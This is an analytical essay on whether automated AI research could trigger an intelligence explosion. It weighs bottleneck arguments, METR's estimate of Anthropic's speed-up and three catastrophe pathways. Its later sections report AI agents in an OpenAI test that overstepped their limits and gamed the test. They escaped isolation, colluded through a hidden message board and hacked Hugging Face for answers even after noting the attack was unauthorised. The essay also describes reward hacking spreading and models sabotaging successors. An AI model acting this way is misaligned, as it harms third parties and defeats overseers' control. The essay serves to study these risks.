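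The bigger problem is that the projection leaves out limits on compute and data. It also leaves out an initial speed-up from automation. When AI first takes over all the research, the workforce jumps in size, so progress should speed up at once, whatever r is. Forethought estimates this initial speed-up at between 2 and 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. GovAI doesn't count it because its calculation starts from today's pace. So even if r is below 1, there could be several years of very fast progress that gradually slows down.

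### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory replaces a few thousand people with millions of AI systems but has the same chips, the new researchers will spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run. Choosing better experiments would help, but it isn't clear how much.

This objection is strongest if researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, because small experiments can mislead. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that more efficient software doesn't relieve the compute shortage in that case. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so developers use the saving to train a better model, and new ideas have to be tested at that model's scale.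 A laboratory that could run three frontier-scale experiments a year can still run only three, and adding researchers doesn't raise that number if the supply of chips is fixed. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

Whitfill and Wu tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the laboratories' response gives some idea of whether compute and researchers can replace each other. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other; if it is below 1, the scarcer one limits progress. Using raw computing power as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that compute would not block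 an explosion. Using frontier-scale experiments instead, they got −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

Neither result is reliable. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption in effect fixes the number of frontier experiments throughout the data, and they acknowledge that it means the second estimate "could be badly wrong". They also don't know which of the two models is right. GovAI fairly calls the evidence on compute mixed.

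A milder version of the objection weakens GovAI's projection more, because it comes from the same paper as the estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill calculate that the effective r would be a third of their original estimate if compute and labour can partly replace each other, compute accounts for about two-thirds of research, and AI increases only the labour. Even the highest central estimate would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, so there would be no self-sustaining explosion in any of the three subfields.

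The best reply is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Developers already use scaling laws, formulas that predict how a large model will perform from the results of much smaller ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind makes research faster without changing whether it keeps accelerating. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones. GovAI thinks more research could plausibly improve these predictions. If experiments don't have to grow with the frontier, more efficient software also reduces the compute each one needs, so the number of experiments rises along with the number of researchers.

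Even if compute is a bottleneck, AI research could speed up enormously before the bottleneck takes hold. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which research needs both compute and researchers. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Progress would then stop accelerating, but a year's worth would take about 12 days, which easily counts as an intelligence explosion in GovAI's sense.

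The figure of 30 depends heavily on ρ, a negative number that describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If the two inputs have equal weight, the formula caps the speed-up at 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 at Davidson's value of −0.2 but only 2 at −1 (author's arithmetic). In a passage Davidson quotes, Epoch AI says it knows of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

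Laboratories have far more compute per researcher than they had ten years ago, and research hasn't stalled for lack of people, so labour and raw compute probably aren't strict complements. This is limited evidence, and it is weaker still for frontier experiments, because those have grown larger too.

The compute objection therefore makes the projection of 1.5 years unreliable. It doesn't rule out a speed-up of several times or more, nor does it rule out the hardware loops, since they would add the missing chips.

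### Data

Models learn from data, and automated AI researchers can't think up facts about the world. GovAI expects the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts can write new examples, but they may have little to teach a system that outperforms them.

Developers have got around this in mathematics and programming by letting a model generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that work. The method depends on a quick and reliable way to check answers. AI research suits it well, because an AI system can change training code, run it and see whether the result is better. Biology suits it less well, because checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

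The loop could therefore accelerate the abilities used in AI research while others lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help to optimise AI "narrow" and those that matter in the rest of the economy "broad". An explosion limited to narrow abilities would be less dangerous in some ways, but a system with superhuman programming skill would still be a serious worry for anyone defending a computer network.

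The extent to which data limits the loop also depends on what has caused software progress so far. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most of that progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. They suggest experiments to separate the two, because existing studies rely on statistics from published papers and can't control which data a developer used.

### Tasks that resist automation

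If AI can do only part of the research, the remaining human work may limit how fast research goes. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the tasks instantly and people do the other 10 percent. If every task is indispensable, moving all the human researchers to those remaining tasks makes research only ten times as fast.

If 90 percent of research work is automated and AI labour is unlimited, research could go at most ten times as fast in the worst case, where a laboratory can't make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another. Tadepalli's model allows laboratories to do this partly. At the model's main setting for this, research could go up to about 370 times as fast (author's arithmetic from Tadepalli's formula). Nobody has measured the right setting for AI research, and GovAI says there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

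Tadepalli's main contribution is to separate two kinds of progress that a single r combines. Efficiency lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, while capability lets those researchers do tasks that no AI could do before. The usual models treat them as substitutes, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because with efficiency alone the tasks that only humans can do become the bottleneck, and with capability alone the same number of AI researchers is spread over more and more tasks.

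Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. The return on capability is then 3.45, far above the 1 that an explosion requires, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is 1.07, as in the table above. Both returns were high enough for an explosion in 49 percent of simulated cases. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the simulation only reflects how widely the published inputs vary. The simulation also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so the objections about compute still apply.

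On these numbers, hard-to-automate tasks are a smaller obstacle than efficiency. But this result depends on the assumption that a task is hard for AI only because it is long. An experienced scientist might take ten minutes to decide which of two research directions is worth a year's work, and AI could still be bad at making that decision. Ord makes the related point that even an infinite time horizon would show only that AI is perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests.

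AI progress can also begin to speed itself up before research is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point currently adds 9 percent, and they think this figure has been rising.

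### Long training runs

A frontier training run can take three months or more, and a model can't be used until its training finishes, however many AI researchers a developer has. If nothing else changed, a developer could use each new model to help build the next only about four times a year.

That would make GovAI's tenfold speed-up harder to sustain. At ten times today's pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks, or between six and seven times during a three-month training run. Each new model would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the one before it (author's arithmetic), unless most of the progress came from improvements that don't need a full training run.

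Developers can make such improvements by giving a finished model further training or improving the software around it that lets it use tools and check its work. More efficient algorithms can also shorten the training run. GovAI says it is unclear how far these improvements can go. Ord is sceptical of the fastest loops. An AI system can redesign its surrounding software in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. At the other extreme, replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

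Ord thinks the generation time will probably shrink for a while and then reach a minimum. If each round still improves AI by a similar proportion, progress speeds up as machines take over from people, settles at a fast but steady rate of growth, and then levels off as the system approaches its limits. The danger of the fast period would depend on how short a round can get and how much AI improves in each one, and neither figure is public.

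## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

AI is already speeding up AI research, but people outside the companies can't easily tell by how much. The best independent estimate, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), covers only Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

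### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of the material they saw in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The material included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and didn't give METR unrestricted access to its systems or unreleased models.

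The figure of two is a judgement rather than a measurement. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and the staff who worked on the assessment disagreed among themselves.

The nearest thing to a measurement of the speedup is the growth of Anthropic's capability index, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Some of the evidence comes from models that the public can't use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that including the newest internal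 models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. The drop makes sense if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which METR lists as one reason its estimate may be too high. A company that starts behind its rivals can double its pace just by catching up. METR also warns that the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. Other evidence points the other way, since some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

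METR had little obvious reason to exaggerate. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the group takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it, Lorica reports. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate (author's arithmetic). METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

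The 80 percent is the hardest figure for outsiders to check. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone who fears an intelligence explosion, although it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

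Outsiders have proposed other explanations using the scores they can see. One comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that a pseudonymous writer began on the forum LessWrong in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because agents weren't good enough yet. About a year later, Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount. Since each company's rate has doubled once, nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's.

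METR's account also gives other causes a large role in late 2025, but it is hard to reconcile fully with this one. If something other than AI assistance caused most of the first jump, and AI assistance causes most of the speed-up now, the other causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew. That could have happened, because the gains from a new training method may run out, but the public index scores can't be used to tell whether it did.

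Part of the rise could also come from model size, since Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, in 2026. Another LessWrong user replotted METR's graph (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) and found that the scores also fit a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A company can't repeat a one-off jump just by waiting, so this reading implies less acceleration in future. The speed-up would still be considerable, and nobody has formally tested this reading against METR's.

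The last rival explanation is faster growth in spending and other inputs. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to this growth. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because laboratories also use computing power to run the AI agents that write code and design experiments, and they have increased this use enormously. If Anthropic rents more chips so that more copies of Claude can do research, both AI and spending have contributed, and we can't cleanly assign a percentage to each.

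The difference matters because spending can't keep multiplying forever. Anthropic has already committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

These objections weaken the 80 percent figure more than they weaken the finding that Anthropic has sped up. METR's staff saw evidence the critics haven't seen, but a reader who gives the critics some weight could reasonably put AI's contribution well below METR's central estimate.

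### Why twelvefold productivity doesn't mean twelvefold progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR estimates. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, staff using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR thinks the company as a whole is moving about twice as fast.

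Some of the gap is probably due to overstatement. When METR (2026) surveyed people about using AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Value can rise less than speed because some of the extra work is less important. For example, a researcher with an AI assistant might make 12 charts in the time one used to take, even if only two would be worth making.

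People may also be thinking only of the tasks they give to AI. If AI makes half of someone's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast (author's arithmetic).

A claim of this kind is extraordinary if taken literally. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the nonprofit Redwood Research, examined an earlier one. Read literally, fourfold productivity means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post described this as very unlikely. On the same reading, a twelvefold gain would require 12 hours of work in each hour.

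Code output is less subjective than a poll, but it is also an imperfect measure of research speed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR put this figure into several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa 2026). He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

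Even a true twelvefold gain in labour wouldn't make research 12 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. If labour has one-third of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, and compute is fixed, 12 times as much labour makes research about 2.3 times as fast (12^(1/3), author's arithmetic). This is close to METR's estimate, so the employees and METR could both be roughly right. But the match could be a coincidence, because Anthropic's compute was growing too and nobody knows the right weights.

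### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met when two years of progress happen in one year and AI is plausibly responsible for the doubling. Anthropic's position on whether it has reached the threshold changed quickly in 2026.

In February Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low. METR (2026) reviewed that judgement in May and agreed with it, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it.

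Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic now rated the risk from automated research as low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the public report understated the acceleration.

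By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. It first amended its share-offering document on 2 November, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording of that document with the second amendment and with the system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report Anthropic published with its newest model.

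| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | Research is not yet twice as fast |
| 2 November | First amended share-offering document | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | The July models had plausibly crossed it already |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
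| 10 November | Second amended share-offering document | Anthropic has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Anthropic was judging different things in the last two rows, so they don't contradict each other. In the system card, it judged whether one model had met the threshold. In the share-offering document, it judged the company's rate of progress and where its next models would take it. A company could expect its unfinished models to meet a threshold that none of its existing models meets. The determination therefore doesn't imply that Anthropic has a secret model that has already met the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had not relied on "what we have observed from current models".

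Judging the threshold this way makes sense because a change of pace shows up only after several models, so a company that waited for firm evidence would notice the doubling months late. Tests of individual models are also becoming less useful. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. METR has the same problem with models that anyone can use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

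But outsiders can't check a forecast about models they haven't seen, and METR's figures are too uncertain to resolve the question. If AI has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, Anthropic is just short of a doubling, but the margin of uncertainty is much larger than that gap. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

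Anthropic's motives are also mixed. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk early, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy. That analysis will be most useful if it includes the evidence for AI's share of the speed-up.

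### AI as an assistant and AI in charge

In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball separates two things that people call recursive self-improvement. In "weak recursion", a technology is an important input into making better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make more iron or railways carried the materials for new railways. In "strong recursion", which Ball thinks has never happened, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor. Ball writes in a personal capacity, but he works at OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic with its own interest in using AI for research.

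METR's assessment is good evidence of weak recursion, as Ball accepts, but poor evidence of strong recursion. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. Ball also points out that someone has to specify a "well-specified task", and he suspects this is usually a human researcher following a manager's priorities.

Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. But people still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The figure describes how the company divides up its work, not how fast the research moves. Claude could lead a quarter of the work while contributing much less than a quarter of the important ideas.

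In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested more directly what AI can do on its own. They took research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and newer models may do better. Still, the results fit McCandlish's reading of METR's assessment, which is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

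Data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work also suggest that AI needs a lot of supervision. Naam calculates that AI completes 80 percent of real research tasks at OpenAI only if they would take a person about 16 minutes or less, and at Google about nine minutes or less. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Forecasts that extrapolate from capability indexes and METR's time horizons give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

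Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would shrink the gaps to factors of about three and four (author's arithmetic).

Naam's stronger evidence is that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. A fixed difference between experts and other programmers can't explain the slow growth, but a change in the tasks might, if researchers give AI messier problems as they come to trust it more.

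This is all consistent with METR's estimate, because an assistant that reliably does 16-minute tasks can save a researcher a great deal of time if the researcher chooses the tasks and checks the results. But Naam's figures are evidence against the idea that AI systems are already close to running long research projects by themselves.

Ball's distinction is less helpful for predicting how fast AI will improve, because weak recursion might be enough for an intelligence explosion. Ball expects that weak recursion could make progress over the next year faster than ever before. Even if people remained in charge of every project, years of progress could happen in months.

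Whether AI progress can keep speeding itself up depends on how strongly each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. Based on estimates by Cunningham and colleagues, this feedback is about 60 percent as strong as it would need to be (author's arithmetic from their figures). If that is right, AI could double the pace of research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, and any further speed-up would need something else, such as more chips. But the estimates are rough and predate METR's findings.

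METR looked for obstacles to further AI progress at Anthropic and saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would block it in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The dates are possible, but they are based on a few months of one company's ratings of itself. They also assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads, and the rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study are a reason to doubt that.

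## How an intelligence explosion could lead to catastrophe

Fast AI progress isn't harmful in itself, and an intelligence explosion could bring benefits such as new medicines ten years early. It would lead to catastrophe only if something else went wrong, and GovAI's September 2026 paper describes three ways that could happen. Dangerous abilities could arrive before defences against them, people could lose control of AI systems, or a state or company could become too powerful for anyone to restrain.

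### Capabilities that arrive before defences

In the biological version of this pathway, faster research produces an AI system with expert ability in biology. Someone uses the system to make a contagious pathogen, which spreads before doctors have a vaccine or treatment.

AI could help doctors too, and might design a vaccine as quickly as it designs a virus. But a virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each person. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public in January 2020, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only those two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after months of trials and manufacturing.

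Attack and defense are more evenly balanced in software, because an AI that finds security holes can also help repair them. But defenders have to test and install each repair, and a hospital with an overworked IT department may take weeks.

The order in which AI abilities develop also matters. A developer might build a model that can help design a pathogen before it has safeguards that reliably stop the model from helping people who would misuse it. If the developer would have a year to close that gap at today's pace of progress, it would have about five weeks if progress were ten times faster.

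This pathway links the intelligence explosion to the weapons story. A person does the harm with help from a model that arrived too early, so the AI doesn't have to escape or have aims of its own. If open-weight developers also automate their research, downloadable models would reach dangerous abilities sooner than anyone now plans for, but if only one closed company speeds up, those abilities might stay behind its safeguards for longer.

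The laboratory work is the weakest step in this argument. A virus can spread by itself, but an attacker must make it first, and faces the same physical delays as a vaccine maker. AI research could also accelerate without making AI much better at biology, because answers in biology take so long to check.

### Loss of control over AI systems

In a fully automated lab, AI systems would write the training code, invent the practice tasks, grade the answers and test the finished model. People would see less of the work, and GovAI warns that they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems.

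A flaw could then pass by accident from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a model has learned to cheat on programming tasks, and its developer uses it to write and grade thousands of tasks for its successor. If the model doesn't mark cheating as a mistake, some of those tasks will reward cheating. The successor learns to cheat too, perhaps more skilfully, then helps train the next model. Test scores rise the whole time, which looks like progress to the people in charge.

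Some of the conditions for this already exist. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by Fortune, describes companies running tens of thousands of training exercises at once and relying on other AI models to set up and monitor them. People can see the scores rise and miss bad behaviour that a model is learning. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes, and it became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one of these, it reportedly attacked computers outside its assignment to get the right answers. The experiment showed the habit spreading between kinds of task within a single model, but not passing to a successor.

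A model might also deliberately sabotage its successors so that they share its aims. This would be harder to catch, because the model would try to hide the sabotage and might be one of the systems doing the checking. GovAI describes reliable oversight of AI by AI as an unsolved problem and points out that recent models have become harder to oversee.

A surviving flaw leads to catastrophe only if it becomes a lasting aim that conflicts with what people want, in a system that can keep acting on it after people notice. This step has the least evidence behind it. Models often cheat on tests, but there is much less evidence that they pursue aims of their own over long periods. Developers can also retrain a flawed model if they find the flaw in time.

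### A state or company with unchecked power

People could also keep full control of their AI systems and use them to dominate everyone else. Governments, courts and companies can restrain each other partly because none of them can vastly out-think the rest. That might change if only one of them controlled the AI systems produced by an intelligence explosion.

A short lead matters more when progress is faster. Suppose two developers have the same number of chips and one is three months behind. At today's pace, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's. If both progress ten times as fast, the leader's software is about 100 times as efficient (author's arithmetic), and the leader could do a great deal with that advantage in three months.

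GovAI's main example is a state that turns a modest military lead into a decisive one, perhaps in cyberspace. Inside a country, people with secret access to the best systems could use them to try to influence important officials one by one. If AI also did much of the work of government, anyone trying to seize power would need cooperation from fewer people.

A government that expects an intelligence explosion to make its rival unbeatable has a reason to act first, by hacking the rival's laboratories or threatening its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects for this reason. Because governments act on what they believe, a false report of an intelligence explosion could start a conflict as easily as a true one.

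The doubtful step in the argument is from better software to power over people who resist. A 100-fold gain in software efficiency wouldn't by itself disarm a nuclear-armed submarine. Rivals might copy or steal the leader's methods, and some new abilities might help defenders more than attackers. If the leader were a company, its own government could also send in the police, but only if it knew what the company had built.

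### The 2025 workshop

Some researchers began to plan for automated AI research before it was far along. In 2025, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings together Chinese and Western scientists, held a two-day workshop with 20 participants. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting proposals. Its authors came from Western organisations, including Redwood Research, FAR AI and the Montreal institute Mila, and from Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI, Fudan University and Tsinghua University in China. None listed a large American AI company as an employer, though such companies would have to carry out much of what the paper recommends.

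In 2024, international scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper starts from this red line, but it isn't clear what should count as approval. For example, a manager who accepts a thousand AI-written changes a day has approved them all but probably hasn't understood many of them. The paper therefore recommends four more specific precautions, which apply at two thresholds.

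| Threshold | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development | Understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does the work |
| | Detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs |
| | Quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges |
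| AI could rapidly improve itself to catastrophic abilities | Protect critical AI software well enough that neither people nor AI systems can steal it |

If METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is roughly right, Anthropic has probably crossed the first threshold on a plain reading. The stricter security at the second threshold makes sense because a thief with enough chips could get both the stolen model and any improved versions it could make of itself.

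Clymer and colleagues also considered the possibilities that society would adapt too slowly and that AI agents would sabotage later models, which are two of the three pathways GovAI later described. The views of twenty people at a workshop on this subject are weak evidence of what AI experts in general think. But the paper does show that researchers from Chinese and Western institutions could agree on specific precautions, although their governments had not.

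### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents while testing how well several models could hack with their usual safeguards reduced. It gave the agents software to break into, and meant to keep them off the internet and separate from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions by leaving messages for each other in a shared system for installing software and using weaknesses in that system to reach the internet. Some then searched outside services for the answers to their test. They broke into one of these services, Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, using leaked login details and previously unknown software flaws.

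METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack and estimated that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026).

The attack didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the answer to their task by cheating, but some carried on because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, which OpenAI's version didn't do. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93 percent came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Financiarul reports an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat.

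Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but continued anyway. When one agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI's containment failed more than once. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages on a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July didn't know about the board. They rebuilt the software system, which happened to erase the board, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

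The agents' cooperation is a problem for safety testing generally, because a developer that tests agents one at a time will underestimate what they can do if they find a way to pool their work. The investigation also shows how much people already depend on AI to oversee AI, since there were so many records that the investigators used AI agents to help read them. Some of the activity had left no record. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

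OpenAI then strengthened its controls, but they failed again on 20 September, when another agent got out during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes this episode based on a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. If the timing is right, detection had become much faster since the summer, but the response was still limited by how quickly people acted.

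The agents in the July incident were hacking rather than designing better AI, so it was not an intelligence explosion. It wasn't a takeover either, because the agents were looking for test answers, and OpenAI could stop the tests and lock away the weights of the model mainly responsible. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests.

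*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers a three-level scale for loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The Hugging Face incident fits the mildest category. Some other definitions collected in the paper would exclude it entirely, because they require that people have no clear way to regain control.

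### Whether poor engineering explains it

Many specialists blame OpenAI rather than its models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at the company, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. She also thinks talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI by excusing the company and making its products look powerful. Newport blames "sloppiness" in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?* and argues that these systems did what their designers built them to do, including getting around network restrictions and breaking into servers. Stephen Casper of Harvard says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the tests appeared to be poorly isolated and monitored.

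This is hard to dispute as an explanation of how the agents got out, since a test computer with no connection to the outside world can't attack Hugging Face. But Newport goes too far in treating the agents' behaviour as unsurprising. OpenAI had told them to attack the test software, not another company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer did not intend, to solve hard tasks.

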